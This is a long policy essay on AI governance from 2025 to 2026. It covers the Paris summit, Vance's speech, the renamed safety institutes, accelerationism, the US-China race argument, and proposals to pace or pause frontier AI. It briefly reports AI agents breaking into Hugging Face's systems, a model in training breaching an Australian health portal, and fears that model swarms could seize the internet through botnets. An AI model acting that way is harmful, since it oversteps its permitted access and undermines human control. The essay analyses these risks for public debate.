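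On that second day, shortly after Vance had spoken, Macron insisted on a "need for rules", according to the Oman Observer's *AI development 'needs rules', says Macron* (2025). He argued, as Schumer had in 2023, that people will reject AI if they cannot trust it. The two speeches are compatible if he wanted fewer rules for building data centres and some rules for the AI that runs in them. But he also wanted simpler rules for bringing AI to market, and he did not explain which existing rules Europe could drop. The Oman Observer reported that the leaders largely agreed that 2025 was not the year for new AI regulation.

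Narendra Modi, India's prime minister and the summit's co-chair, used the language of both camps. In the address published by PMO India, his office, he called for collective efforts to set standards that would "address risks, and build trust", but said governance was also about promoting innovation and giving the Global South access to computing power, talent and data. As an example of bias, he said that an app asked to draw a person writing with their left hand would probably draw a right-hander, because right-handers dominate its training data. Near the end, he spent two sentences on more extreme fears, saying that some people worry about machines becoming more intelligent than humans, but that only humans hold the key to "our collective future". He may have meant this as a statement of responsibility rather than a prediction, because he went on to say that a sense of responsibility "must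 guide us".

### Vance's speech

Vance, the American vice president, spoke next. He told the summit that he had come to talk about "AI opportunity", not AI safety (Vance, 2025, *Remarks*). He made several claims, some much stronger than others.

His main economic claim was that excessive regulation "could kill a transformative industry just as it's taking off". As evidence, he said that more than half of the roughly $700 billion the world was expected to spend on AI in 2028 would probably go to the United States, and he credited this to its open regulatory environment. But he had just listed other American advantages, including chip design and the most advanced algorithms, and comparing two economies can't separate the effects of these from the effect of regulation. His European examples were the Digital Services Act, which covers online content, and the GDPR, the EU's data protection law.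 He had a point about small firms, for which legal advice is a heavier burden than for Google, and he said that some had blocked European users to avoid the cost. But we can't infer much from either law about the effects of requiring safety tests for a few very expensive models.

Vance also argued that safety rules protect large companies from competition. He said that those demanding the most regulation are very often the firms that already lead the market, so politicians should ask whether a rule would benefit the public or the incumbent. This is known as regulatory capture, in which an industry shapes regulation to its own advantage. Miles Brundage, who had left OpenAI partly so that people would take his policy views more seriously, agreed that capture was a danger. But in *Emergency blog post*, written that day, he pointed out that others besides big technology firms were warning of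 serious risks. He added that company leaders were still raising the alarm under Trump, though they had little incentive to. Rules can also address Vance's concern by exempting small developers. Biden's reporting requirement applied only to the largest models, so graduate students and start-ups would hardly ever have encountered it.

Vance's third complaint was about political bias. He recalled image generators that had depicted George Washington as black, which many people across politics found absurd, and promised that his administration would ensure that American AI was "free from ideological bias". Although his speech opposed government interference, keeping this promise would give the government influence over AI products, because it would have to decide what counts as bias.

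On foreign threats, he was closer to safety advocates than he sounded. He promised to protect American AI and chips from "theft and misuse" and to stop adversaries from acquiring AI capabilities "that threaten all of our people". He warned countries that buying cheap technology from authoritarian regimes meant "chaining your nation to an authoritarian master". He did not name China, but The Daily Signal (2025), a conservative outlet that welcomed the speech, was certain he meant China. Brundage liked this part. He thought security could become "the new safety" because it was just as neglected and urgent, but both Republicans and Democrats could support it.

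Vance made his most confident claims about jobs and gave the least evidence for them. He said AI "is not going to replace human beings" and would bring workers higher wages. Brundage, who had helped build a team working on the subject, replied that there was no plan to ensure this.

He ended with a story about the sword of the Marquis de Lafayette, the French officer who fought in the American Revolution. He said such weapons are dangerous in the wrong hands and "incredible tools for liberty and prosperity in the right hands". The comparison fits misuse, which depends on who holds the weapon, but not the loss of control that the United States had acknowledged as a risk at Bletchley, because a sword cannot act on its own. Vance also said that safety concerns would not all "go out the window". Brundage noted that this acknowledged the issue more plainly than a leaked draft of the summit's statement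 had.

Supporters saw Vance's speech as a change of direction. The R Street Institute's *Vice President JD Vance Resets the Global AI Agenda* said he had "reset the global dialogue" and praised his preference for innovation without prior permission. Richards (2025), at the US Chamber of Commerce, the country's largest business lobby, called the speech a "much-needed paradigm shift" away from the safety debates of the earlier summits.

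### Why the United States and Britain did not sign

The United States gave no official reason for refusing to sign the declaration, though Vance's speech suggests several. LBC's *UK did not sign AI communique over ‘opportunity and security’ concerns* (2025) mentioned reports that the Americans disliked the wording, which was said to include "sustainable and inclusive AI". These reports are easy to believe, because the Trump administration was opposing similar language in other policy areas.

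Britain's explanation was more puzzling. Starmer's spokesman complained that the text lacked "practical clarity" on global governance and avoided "harder questions" about national security. He denied that Britain was following the Americans. The Law Gazette concluded that the two countries had refused to sign "apparently for contrary reasons", and that Britain found the statement too vague. In the BBC's *UK and US refuse to sign international AI declaration*, Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, which researches the social effects of AI, said it was difficult to work out what the government disagreed with.

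Britain's criticism of the text was accurate, since it contained almost nothing about national security. But Britain had promoted the Bletchley declaration, which also offered little practical clarity on governance, and countries often sign a weak statement and ask for a stronger one next time. Britain did sign separate agreements in Paris on sustainability and cybersecurity, so it had no general objection to the summit. The government was still giving the same explanation in July 2025, when a minister wrote to a member of the House of Lords who had asked about the decision (Twycross, 2025). A wish to avoid a public split with Washington in the first weeks of Trump's term would explain the decision better, but no official has confirmed that motive.

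*US, UK decline to sign Paris AI summit declaration* (Hallam, 2025) reported that China did sign, which surprised some observers. Israel, Saudi Arabia, the Philippines and Türkiye had joined the Bletchley declaration and are also missing from the Paris list, but their absence attracted much less attention.

### The renamed institutes

On 14 February 2025, three days after the summit, the British government renamed the AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. Peter Kyle, then the technology secretary, said it would concentrate on dangers with security implications, such as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child abuse images, rather than on bias or freedom of speech. A new team would work with the Home Office to study criminal misuse. This reversed part of the remit Sunak had given the institute, which was to examine bias and misinformation as well as extreme risks.

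Much of the institute's work stayed the same. It kept testing models before and after release, still with the companies' consent, and kept studying whether people could lose control of AI. That research is why it could advise Burnham about recursive self-improvement in November 2026. The new name fits the research poorly, because security usually means protection from an enemy, such as a thief or a hostile state, and no enemy was directing the models that attacked Hugging Face in July 2026. The institute might have missed this problem if it had studied only threats from enemies.

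In June 2025 the American counterpart became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. Its new name also dropped "safety", but did not replace it with "security". Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, told the centre to look for risks in cybersecurity, biology and chemical weapons, to examine foreign models for hidden weaknesses, and to resist burdensome regulation of American technology by other governments. The last task made it partly an advocate for the industry whose products it tests, a role the British institute did not have. Neither institute could stop a company from releasing a model, before or after its name changed.

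### New Delhi and Starmer's last speech on AI

India hosted the next summit in February 2026 and called it the AI Impact Summit. The organisers built the programme around "people, planet and progress", and one of seven working groups dealt with safe and trusted AI. The programme matched what Modi had asked for in Paris, where he spoke of risk mainly as one of several matters for governments to address together. It was the first summit in the series held in a developing country, and India had more to gain from cheap access to AI than from rules for a handful of American and Chinese companies.

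Kanishka Narayan, who attended for Britain, was the minister for artificial intelligence and online safety, according to a caption in Chatham House's *What the UK government should do on AI and tech policy* (2026). By then, British ministers often meant online safety when they said "safety". On 8 June 2026, Starmer (2026) said in *Prime Minister’s speech at London Tech Week 2026* that the country could ignore AI, "remove the guardrails completely", or back British companies while making sure that working people benefited. He feared that removing the guardrails would lead to neglected communities, wealth and power in fewer hands, and "an increasingly unsafe world online" for children.

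Starmer said that the government's care for working people "must start with safety". His examples were explicit images made with Grok, the chatbot from Musk's xAI, and nude pictures that children send and receive on their phones. He threatened to change the law if companies did not prevent the latter. These are real harms, and a prime minister can act on them quickly. But he did not mention extinction, loss of control or dangerous capabilities, even though Anthropic had restricted Claude Mythos Preview two months earlier because of its hacking ability. He promised about £400 million for specialist AI chips and said that the pace of change "will not slow down", as if governments could not affect it.

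On the same day, two weeks before Starmer resigned, his technology secretary called AI the engine of "economic power and hard power" and said the government was determined to "win for Britain" (Kendall, 2026, *Liz Kendall's speech at AI Adoption Summit*). She promised to seize the opportunities, and then to deal with the risks.

### Why the wording changed

Europeans had begun the turn before Trump's election, which made it faster and much more abrupt. Starmer's government commissioned Clifford's plan in July 2024, four months before Americans voted, and France had also chosen the name "Action Summit" before the vote. Trump's election does explain Vance's speech and the end of Biden's order. The Gulf Times reported that the American repeal had also increased pressure on the EU to regulate lightly, so that its companies could keep up.

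In January 2025 DeepSeek, a Chinese start-up, made a new reasoning model freely available, and the share price of Nvidia, the American chip designer, fell by 17 per cent, as Hallam recalled. DeepSeek released the model on the day Trump revoked Biden's order and a week after Starmer published his plan, so it cannot have caused either decision. It probably influenced the mood in Paris, where a cheap Chinese rival made Vance's warnings more persuasive and gave some hope to Europeans who had assumed that only the richest American companies could compete. DeepSeek's success could equally have supported the case for safety, because it suggested that advanced capabilities would spread quickly and to people nobody had vetted.

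Weak growth explains more of what happened in Europe. Computer Weekly connected the talk in Paris with a warning from Mario Draghi, the former president of the European Central Bank, that Europe's "innovation gap" with the United States and China was an "existential challenge". Draghi published his report in September 2024, a year after von der Leyen had spoken of a threat to humanity's existence. Britain had the same worry about growth under both parties. Sunak called AI an answer to the western world's search for higher productivity in the same speech in which he warned of extinction. But weak growth does not explain the American turn well, because the American economy was growing faster than Europe's.

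The case for lobbying as an explanation rests mainly on access. The New World reported that many technology leaders had raised money for Trump's return to office and that his chief AI adviser, Sacks, was a major technology investor. When the Action Plan came out in July 2025, Vance warned a cheering crowd against regulating "ourselves to death" at an event with the hosts of a podcast run by technology investors, according to Fortune (2025). Starmer told the technology executives at his June 2026 speech that people in the room had shaped Britain's approach "in no small part". This shows that companies had access to politicians, but not that the politicians would have chosen differently without it. The industry was also divided. Vance accused large companies of lobbying for safety rules, while investors and the Chamber of Commerce applauded him for opposing those rules.

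The main reason for the shift may have been that the disasters politicians had discussed at Bletchley were still hypothetical in February 2025, after hundreds of millions of people had used chatbots. That was weak evidence against the warnings, since the Bletchley signatories had been worried about the most significant capabilities of frontier models, which were still increasing, and Sunak had called loss of control unlikely from the start. Vance did not argue that anyone had disproved the warnings. Because no disaster had happened, he could call them "hand-wringing" and talk about power plants instead.

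## The argument for speed, and what accelerationism is

In July 2025, five months after Vance told leaders in Paris that he had not come to talk about AI safety, the Trump administration presented a plan for building AI faster. Goldman (2025), in *Trump's AI agenda hands Silicon Valley the win*, called the launch a victory lap for the "accelerationists", who want companies to develop and deploy AI as quickly as possible and think that too much caution does more harm than good. People use "accelerationism" to mean a philosophical theory, an online movement or a government's industrial policy, and someone who believes in one of these may well find the other two absurd.

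### From Nick Land to Marc Andreessen

The theory comes mainly from Nick Land, a British philosopher who taught at the University of Warwick in the 1990s. He described capitalism and technology as a single self-feeding process in which profits pay for better machines, better machines bring more profit, and each round goes faster than the last. Land did not think that people were steering this process or that humanity would come out of it in a recognisable form, and he wrote about that prospect with relish. His theory is hard to turn into policy because, in his account, the process needs no help from governments. His later writing against democracy also makes him awkward for elected politicians to quote.

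Effective accelerationism, usually shortened to e/acc, began online in 2022. Its name is a play on effective altruism, a philanthropic movement that includes many people who worry about AI. Guillaume Verdon, a physicist who then posted under the name "Beff Jezos", and his co-founders argued that the laws of thermodynamics favour whatever captures and uses more energy. They said intelligence and free markets are very good at this, so people should help both to grow. The conclusion doesn't follow from the physics, because thermodynamics also favours processes such as rusting that people have no duty to promote. The founders also had no particular loyalty to biological life, so they could accept a future in which machines succeeded humans, a position politicians would find hard to put to voters.

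Marc Andreessen, who co-founded the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, brought these ideas to a much wider audience in October 2023 with his "Techno-Optimist Manifesto". The essay has about 5,200 words and roughly 108 statements in 15 parts, according to *Techno-Optimist Manifesto* on Kris Yotam's wiki. One part is called "The Techno-Capital Machine", a phrase Andreessen credited to Land, and his list of "patron saints" includes the pseudonyms of e/acc's founders. Land expected the machine to dispose of people, but Andreessen expected it to make them richer and far more numerous. He thought the planet "dramatically underpopulated", and wrote that "our enemy is deceleration, de-growth, depopulation". Grosser kept both phrases in the artwork *Techno Optimist Manifesto*, which blacks out most of the essay and leaves its calls for growth visible.

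Andreessen's most important claim about AI was that slowing it down would cause deaths, and that letting people die whom AI could have saved was a form of murder. He presented this as a philosophy of material progress and denied that it was political. Meyer (2023) rejected that denial in *Marc Andreessen’s ‘Techno-Optimist Manifesto’ is both political and utopian, despite his denials*. When Dwarkesh Patel, a podcaster who had interviewed Andreessen earlier that year, published counterarguments, Andreessen blocked him on Twitter.

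### What the Trump administration took up

According to Goldman, three officials shared Andreessen's outlook: Sacks, who was then Trump's AI and crypto adviser, Sriram Krishnan, a senior AI adviser at the White House, and Michael Kratsios, who directed its science and technology office. Sacks and Kratsios signed the introduction to the White House's *America's AI Action Plan* (2025) together with Marco Rubio, the secretary of state. Like Andreessen, they thought that private companies would produce enormous benefits if the government removed obstacles. But they also wanted the United States to win the AI race, so they gave the government several jobs that e/acc would leave to the market.

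The most obvious of these is controlling exports. The White House wanted new restrictions on the components of chipmaking machines, and proposed using location-tracking features on advanced chips to make sure that none ended up in hostile countries. Allies might face tariffs if they sold what American firms were not allowed to. The plan also called for a good deal of public investment in automated laboratories, robotics and research on controlling AI systems. Officials pointed to the Defense Production Act for some of the manufacturing money, the same law Biden had used to make AI developers report to the government.

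The administration was willing to put conditions on models too. Federal agencies were to buy language models only from developers whose systems were "free from top-down ideological bias". Government experts would test frontier models for their usefulness in cyberattacks and in making weapons, although only in partnership with the developers. The plan's firmest safety rule is about biology. Institutions that take federal research money would have to order synthetic genetic material from suppliers that screen both orders and customers. The White House wanted this enforced "rather than relying on voluntary attestation", so it did not object to compulsory rules in principle. Trump went further in September 2026, when he boasted of having stopped Anthropic.

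On open models, the plan is closer to e/acc. Anyone can download and modify open-weight models, and the White House wanted more of them because start-ups and universities could use them freely and foreign companies might standardize on American ones. This is in tension with the export controls, because a laboratory in Beijing that cannot legally buy an American chip can still download an American open-weight model. Officials might answer that a model is much less useful to a laboratory without the chips to run and improve it. That is true, and it is an argument for tolerating the risk, but it doesn't remove it.

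### The race argument

When reporters asked Trump in Ireland whether the industry could slow down, he replied that the United States was leading China, according to The News International's *Trump says ‘very negative forces’ are fueling growing concerns over AI* (2026). He wanted to "keep it that way because whoever wins AI wins". The slogan compresses an argument that his officials had set out at length in the Action Plan. It needs at least five premises:

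1. AI will decide which countries are powerful.
2. The United States is ahead but could lose its lead.
3. Rules on AI slow its development.
4. China will not slow down, whatever the United States does.
5. If something goes wrong, people can correct it later.

If all five claims are true, slowing down gives up power for no benefit. Advocates of speed talk least about the claim that mistakes can be corrected later, but their argument depends on it, because a country would gain little from winning the race with an AI it could not control.

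### Power and the American lead

The White House wrote in the plan that "whoever has the largest AI ecosystem will set global AI standards" and gain economically and militarily. Trump called the competition with China "a fight that will define the 21st century", as DIGIT reported. China's minister of state security, Chen Yixin, broadly agrees about the stakes. He described AI as "a new arena for strategic rivalry among major powers" in an article translated by Cowhig (2026). He also argued that algorithms increasingly determine how accurate military strikes are, and might influence who wins a battle. Officials on both sides have budgets to defend, but their agreement is still some evidence that the stakes are high.

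It is less clear what winning would mean. The White House compared AI to the space race, but that race had a finish line on the Moon and AI has none. Even after losing it, the Soviet Union remained a nuclear superpower for 22 years. A better objection is in the White House's own *America's AI Action Plan*, which says that the main obstacle to benefiting from AI is no longer a shortage of models but the slowness of large organisations, such as hospitals, to use them. On the plan's summary page, officials wrote that it is the uses of a technology that "create economic growth, new jobs, and scientific advancements". If so, a country whose best models are some months behind, but which puts AI into its factories faster, could come out ahead.

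For some capabilities, though, being first matters a great deal. A state with the first model that is very good at finding unknown software flaws can exploit those flaws, or repair its own, before anyone else knows they exist. *China spy chief points at US AI models in cyber threat warning* (Martin, 2026) reports that Chen named Anthropic's Claude Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber as signs of a "disruptive upgrade" in hacking. He seems to have had this advantage in mind, but he did not accuse anyone of having used the models against China. Trump's slogan covers both cyberattacks and productivity, but the claim that AI decides national power is fairly strong for the first and much weaker for the second.

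There is good evidence that the American lead is not secure. Castillo and Chan wrote in *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO's call to curb China's AI development* (2026) that Chinese models are often cheaper than American ones and, by some measures, just as capable. American energy capacity has stagnated since the 1970s, according to the White House, while China has rapidly expanded its grid. Goldman cites a Financial Times investigation which found that more than $1 billion worth of Nvidia's advanced chips had reached China in three months despite the chip controls. In September 2026 the FBI and two other American agencies accused Chinese developers of "aggressive, malicious" efforts to distil American models, which means training their own models on the American models' answers. China's commerce ministry called the accusation groundless and said that many AI companies use distillation.

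But these leaks are a poor reason to hurry. If Chinese developers learn from American models, each new American release gives them a better model to learn from, so going faster helps both countries. Better security would protect the lead more directly. Amodei took roughly this view, and wanted tighter chip controls together with slower development.

People who favour speed can reply that the United States has tried controls on chips, which got through anyway, whereas it can always decide how fast its own companies work. They can also point out that Amodei hoped for "an extra year or two" before models reached critical capabilities, which he thought would greatly reduce the risk, in a passage quoted in TechRadar's *Pacing The Frontier*. If the American lead is shorter than that, the United States would lose all of it by slowing down alone for that long. This is a serious objection to acting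 alone, but Amodei had also written that global pacing would require China's cooperation.

### What rules cost

Compulsory tests take time, so rules slow development at least a little, but the Action Plan gives little evidence of how much. The White House complained that Biden's executive order had "foreshadowed an onerous regulatory regime", which is an objection to what might have come next. It gave no example of a model that the order had delayed. Its most concrete complaint was that environmental permits make it "almost impossible" to build data centres and power plants at the necessary speed. That may well be right, but a government could approve construction faster and still require safety tests.

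The same officials gave reasons to think that some rules would speed up adoption. They blamed slow adoption partly on distrust of the technology and a lack of clear standards for governance and reducing risk. They also called the inner workings of frontier systems "poorly understood", and warned that unpredictable behaviour makes advanced AI difficult to use where lives are at stake. A hospital or an army that holds back for these reasons might adopt AI sooner if someone it trusted had tested the product.

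The administration answered that standards need not be laws. It proposed guidelines, meetings between agencies and researchers, and "regulatory sandboxes", where companies can try out AI tools quickly if they share their results. It also listed a complex regulatory landscape among the causes of the problem, so it could fairly say that more statutes might make the problem worse. It is unclear whether voluntary standards are enough to earn trust.

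### Whether China would slow down

Trump has treated the AI race as something Washington cannot alter. In July 2025 he said the United States was in a fast-paced competition "whether we like it or not", in a passage preserved by Thread Reader. But in the same speech he called America "the country that started the AI race", a line the White House posted. If the United States could start the race, it presumably has some influence over how China competes. The best public evidence about China comes from its officials, although they, like Trump, were speaking for an audience.

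Ding Xuexiang, a Chinese vice-premier, answered a question about AI at the World Economic Forum in Davos on 21 January 2025, the day after Trump returned to office. He compared it to driving on an expressway, where drivers don't feel safe accelerating unless they know the brake works. He said China would not "engage in excessive international competition", according to the Chinese Consulate General in Mumbai's *Ding Xuexiang on Enabling AI and Other Scientific and Technological Innovation* (2025). Geopolitechs, a newsletter about Chinese technology policy, uses "unrestrained" instead of "excessive", but both translations leave room for plenty of competition.

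Ding used the image of the brake mainly to dispute the idea that safety reduces speed, since a driver wants good brakes in order to go faster. Many people have nonetheless quoted it as a sign of Chinese caution. He came closer to the American advocates of pacing when he warned that disorderly competition between countries would turn into a "gray rhino", a large and obvious danger that people ignore. He proposed that the United Nations play the central role in writing "strong and effective rules", as it had for nuclear safety and biosecurity.

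Xi Jinping's metaphor was a horse rather than Ding's car. In Shanghai on 17 July 2026, the day after Hugging Face disclosed that AI agents had broken into its systems, he said that China's laws and ethical principles would ensure that "this fine steed of AI gallops with both speed and stability" (Xi, 2026, *Full text*). He called AI a new engine of economic growth and a "rare, historic opportunity". He also asked for laws, monitoring, early warnings and emergency plans so that AI would be "always under human control". None of his four proposals to other countries was for slower development. In one of them, he complained about countries "overstretching the national security concept", plainly a reference to the American chip controls.

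Chen's article in the journal of China's internet regulator is the gloomiest of these statements. He wrote that technology is changing faster than laws and ethical standards, and that China needs a platform for monitoring AI risks and specific laws on AI research and use, according to China Daily's *Minister calls for AI risk control system* (2026). The first danger on his list was that hostile forces would use AI to spread rumours cheaply and threaten China's "political, institutional and ideological security", by which he meant the Communist Party's hold on power. He is therefore less close to Amodei than his proposals might suggest to an American reader. He also worried about foreign spies and about Chinese users who paste sensitive data into foreign chatbots. A government can act on all these fears and still train larger models as fast as it can. Chen wanted innovation to be the "primary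 driving force" and security the "baseline requirement", in Cowhig's translation, so he ranked them much as Ding and Xi had.

China replied to Amodei on 14 September, when the foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun said that "fear-mongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would only hamper global governance of AI (Xinhua, *Fear-mongering will only hamper efforts toward sound global AI governance*, 2026). The words Xinhua quoted do not mention slowing down, though TechRadar and others took them as a rejection of Amodei's proposed slowdown. They may have been, but Guo could also have been responding to Amodei's other proposals. *Beijing calls Amodei's AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* (Stan, 2026) points out that Amodei had also asked Washington not to sell China powerful chips or the equipment to make them, and to crack down on smuggling and on the remote use of foreign data centres.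 He had written that a Chinese lead would be a grave danger to the world. Castillo and Chan reported that the state-run Global Times called his essay a "Cold War playbook" full of "containment provisions targeting China".

These statements are good evidence that China will not slow down on its own, but much weaker evidence that it would refuse a limit that also bound the United States. Lizzi Lee of the Asia Society Policy Institute asked Castillo and Chan what cooperation on safety could look like if Washington was restricting China's access to computing power at the same time. No government would want to agree to slow down while staying permanently behind, and an American president would reject the same terms.

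Game theory distinguishes two versions of the claim that a rival will not slow down. In the first, known as the prisoner's dilemma, each government would rather race whatever the other does. Any agreement between them tends to collapse because both gain by cheating. In the second, each would rather slow down if it could be sure the other was doing so, and races only because it fears being left behind. An agreement can then last, provided that each can check on the other. John Strand, who owns an American cybersecurity company, described this second situation when he told TechRadar that slowing down works only if each side believes the other will do the same. He compared it to the nuclear arms race, in which the rivals eventually started talking about limits.

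Which version is right depends on how dangerous the governments think AI is. If the winner gets the wealth and the weapons and keeps control of them, racing is the better choice even against a rival that has stopped. If the winner might well lose control, racing alone is worse than stopping together. Predicting how China would behave therefore requires knowing what it believes about the risk. Trump says the dangers will not happen, and on that assumption an agreement looks hopeless.

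Another objection is that China may be pursuing a different goal. Angela Zhang of the University of Southern California told a World Economic Forum meeting in China in June 2025 that there was less emphasis there on the next powerful frontier model than on using AI to raise productivity and cut costs, according to the Forum's *Day 3 at ‘Summer Davos’ 2025* (2025). The national "AI Plus" programme fits her description. According to Cowhig, it aims to spread AI through many fields, including farming, medicine, elderly care and city management. But the programme also covers AI-assisted research and foundation models for science, and Chen wanted China to make a "systemic leap" in its AI capabilities. Zhang also spoke more than a year ago, and if Castillo and Chan are right about how good Chinese companies' models have become, Washington can't count on China not competing to build frontier models.

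The best reply for the American side is that even if Beijing signed a fair agreement, American officials would need to know whether China was training a forbidden model in a data centre they had never visited. The dispute over distillation shows how little the two governments trust each other's accounts of what their companies do. This distrust is a reason to work on inspection before promising anything, but it does not show that China would refuse to be inspected.

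### Whether correction can come later

The White House had a reasonable argument for waiting to see what goes wrong. Because American companies are ahead, the risks in their models are "likely to be a preview" of what foreign adversaries will soon have, so the United States gets an early warning and can prepare its defences. To that end, the plan provides for government testing of frontier models and response teams trained for AI incidents. The July 2026 breach gives this view some support, since OpenAI traced it to its own models and deactivated the prototype, and the damage was small.

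But someone has to notice an error before anyone can correct it. Hugging Face announced the July break-in before OpenAI did, and Australia's government learned of the June breach of its health portal only in September. More capable systems might be better at hiding what they have done. In the worst case, people lose control of a system and cannot correct it at all, so it is no use promising to deal with that case when it comes.

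The promise of later correction also conflicts with the premise that China will never slow down. If the United States shouldn't slow down now because a rival is close behind, the same reasoning will apply next year, and with more force if the rival has caught up. The United States would then never have a good time to make corrections that slow it down.

Supporters of speed can reply that a big enough lead would give the winner time to be careful. This strategy is coherent, and it might be the best one available if agreement with China is impossible. It requires someone to decide how big a lead is enough, and to stop when the country has it. In his statement at the front of the Action Plan, Trump asks for "unquestioned and unchallenged global technological dominance", and Rubio called winning the race "non-negotiable" in a White House (2025) press release. Neither said at what point it would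 be safe to ease off.

### Growth, medicine and the cost of delay

Another argument for speed doesn't depend on competition with China or any other country. AI could make people richer and healthier, and delay would postpone those gains. The White House promised an industrial revolution, an information revolution and a renaissance "all at once", with new drugs, new materials and new sources of energy. Xi and Ding speak in similar terms about growth and better lives for China's people. On 14 September 2026, Trump responded to Amodei by saying that AI would do "more good than bad" (Hagstrom, 2026, *Trump responds to rising AI safety concerns*). Amodei could have agreed with that, because even a technology that does far more good than bad can be worth delaying for a year if the delay removes much of the bad.

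Andreessen claims that delay kills people, but safety work done during a delay could also save lives. About 10 million people a year die of cancer. Suppose, generously, that AI will cure every cancer and that slowing down for a year postpones the cure by a year. The delay would then cause about 10 million deaths. Suppose also that the extra year of safety work lowers the chance of AI killing all 8 billion people. Lowering it by 0.125 percentage points would save an expected 10 million lives, as many as the delay loses. Anyone who thinks a year of work would reduce the risk by more than this should favour the delay, even without counting future generations.

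Nobody can measure a risk that small, and advocates of speed can fairly object that cancer patients already exist, while the catastrophe may never happen. Trump would put the risk at zero, which would make any delay a pure loss. Advocates can also argue that an American delay might increase the danger by letting a less careful developer, such as one in China, take the lead. The calculation is still useful because it shows what a person has to believe to reject a year's delay on humanitarian grounds. They have to think that disaster is extremely unlikely, not just unlikely, or that the extra year would do almost nothing to prevent it.

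It is also doubtful that slower frontier development would delay medicine by the same amount. The White House itself warned that predictions made with AI are "of little use" if scientists cannot also run more experiments, and basic research still takes a lot of human labour. If laboratories are the bottleneck, a better model next spring won't bring a drug to patients much sooner. Researchers could also keep using existing models during a slowdown. A long halt in frontier development would be harder to defend, because general-purpose models are becoming more useful in biology and a better one might also speed up laboratory work.

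The plan's introduction promised that AI would help workers by "complementing their work—not replacing it". Later, the plan recommended money to retrain people who lose their jobs to AI, and a new research centre to study the effect on employment. These are sensible precautions, and they show that the administration was less sure about jobs than the introduction suggests.

### Speed outside the two powers

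Leaders in other countries also spoke of a race, but they could not make the whole argument for speed because they had no lead to lose. Von der Leyen wanted Europe to lead in industrial uses of AI, Macron wanted data centres built quickly, and Albanese, after declining to pause, proposed compulsory evaluation of frontier models. These leaders feared depending on foreign technology and missing out on growth. Faster building permits or cheaper chips would help with both, and neither requires a government to leave frontier models untested.

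The two powers compete for these countries as customers. The White House wanted to sell complete packages of American chips, models and applications to any country willing to join "America's AI alliance", and thought letting them turn to rivals would be an "unforced error". Xi offered developing countries 5,000 training places over five years, and offered 30 of them a weather-warning system that uses AI. He also promised cooperation centres with the African Union, the Association of Southeast Asian Nations and several other blocs. A president in Africa or South-East Asia cannot control how fast American and Chinese companies improve their best models, so moving fast on AI mostly means accepting one or both of these offers before a neighbour does.

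European governments also have little control over the pace of AI development. When Starmer said the pace of change "will not slow down", he was closer to stating a fact than an American president would have been, because no law passed in London could slow OpenAI or DeepSeek very much. Google DeepMind has its headquarters in London, so Britain could slow at least one leading developer, but Google could move the work abroad.

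## The argument for limiting the pace

An AI company can move its work abroad if one country restricts it, and its competitors can carry on if it restricts itself. People who want slower development therefore tend to ask for limits that bind several companies or countries at once. In July 2026, 1,171 employees of frontier AI companies made a cautious request of this kind in *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). They wrote that society might need "the option to buy time", and asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools "needed to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". The signatories included OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, and Jared Kaplan, a co-founder of Anthropic.

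The employees did not ask anyone to slow down yet. Amodei did in September, and eleven days later Sanders went further with his bill for a pause and a ban.

### Four kinds of limit

People who talk about slowing AI down may mean pacing, a conditional pause, a moratorium on data centres or a ban on superintelligence.

| Measure | What it limits | Who imposes it | How others would notice a breach | When it ends |
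|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pacing | How quickly companies improve their most capable models | Companies together, with government support | Evaluators inside each company report it | When safety work has caught up |
| Conditional pause | Further training or release of models that fail a test | Developers by agreement, or a legislature | An auditor or regulator tests the models | When developers meet the conditions |
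| Data-centre moratorium | New construction and upgrades, and so the growth of computing power | The government of the country where the sites are | Inspectors see building work or rising power use | When the legislature passes the laws it has asked for |
| Superintelligence ban | Any system above a defined level of ability | A legislature, or many of them by treaty | Regulators test systems in development, or staff speak up | Never, unless legislators repeal it |

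Amodei wrote that pacing "does not mean halting model training or technical progress", which makes a breach hard to define. There is no agreed unit for measuring capability, and a company could exceed a limit through a lucky discovery.

A conditional pause stops work when a specific event occurs, usually a failed safety test. *Coordinated Pausing*, a proposal from the research organisation Centre for the Governance of AI, describes four versions. Developers could pause voluntarily under public pressure, or agree among themselves to pause under certain conditions. They could also let a single auditor test all their models, and agree to pause if any model failed. Or the law could require them to test their models and pause if they found dangerous capabilities. With a shared auditor, a careful company might have to stop because a competitor's model failed, but every company would have a reason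 to care about the others' safety.

The March 2023 open letter called on governments to impose a "moratorium" on training systems more powerful than GPT-4, OpenAI's newest model at the time, if companies did not quickly agree to pause. A moratorium on data centres stops only construction, so companies could still train models on the chips they already have and find ways to get more out of those chips.

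A ban on superintelligence would not by itself restrict AI below the banned level, so companies could approach that level as fast as they liked. Allowing this would be reckless unless the government knew fairly precisely where that level was.

### Amodei's three steps

Amodei still thinks a pause in 2023 would have made "little sense", because the models of the time were too weak to teach researchers much about alignment. Studying them, he wrote, would have been like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. He came to support slower development in 2026 because AI had begun to speed up its own development and OpenAI's models had attacked Hugging Face. He feared that a more capable swarm of models could take over the entire internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers, and do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage.

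Amodei's plan starts with outside evaluators, such as the non-profit AI testing organisation METR, working inside each frontier company with much the same access as its employees. They would report incidents and check whether the company was keeping its safety commitments. Amodei wanted them to examine how companies train their models as well as the finished products. The June break-in at the Australian health portal shows why this matters, since the model responsible was still in training. Anthropic committed to this step at once, and its evaluators had started work by 30 November, according to Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026).

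Evaluators can only observe AI development, but the next step would slow it by having companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on "limits on the rate of unchecked AI progress".

In the last step, the United States and other democracies would try to reach agreement with authoritarian governments, "to the extent this is possible". The Toda Peace Institute criticized this order in *The limits of a coalition of democracies*, doubting that other countries would cooperate with a system that rich democracies had designed and then presented to them. Amodei said that the steps need not happen strictly in order, so he could accept earlier talks with everyone else. He would find it harder to reconcile those talks with the chip controls he also wants.

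He hoped to gain an extra year or two for researchers to work out what happens inside models and build models whose alignment they could trust more, and for companies to improve their security. He also wanted to give the public more time to decide how AI should be used.

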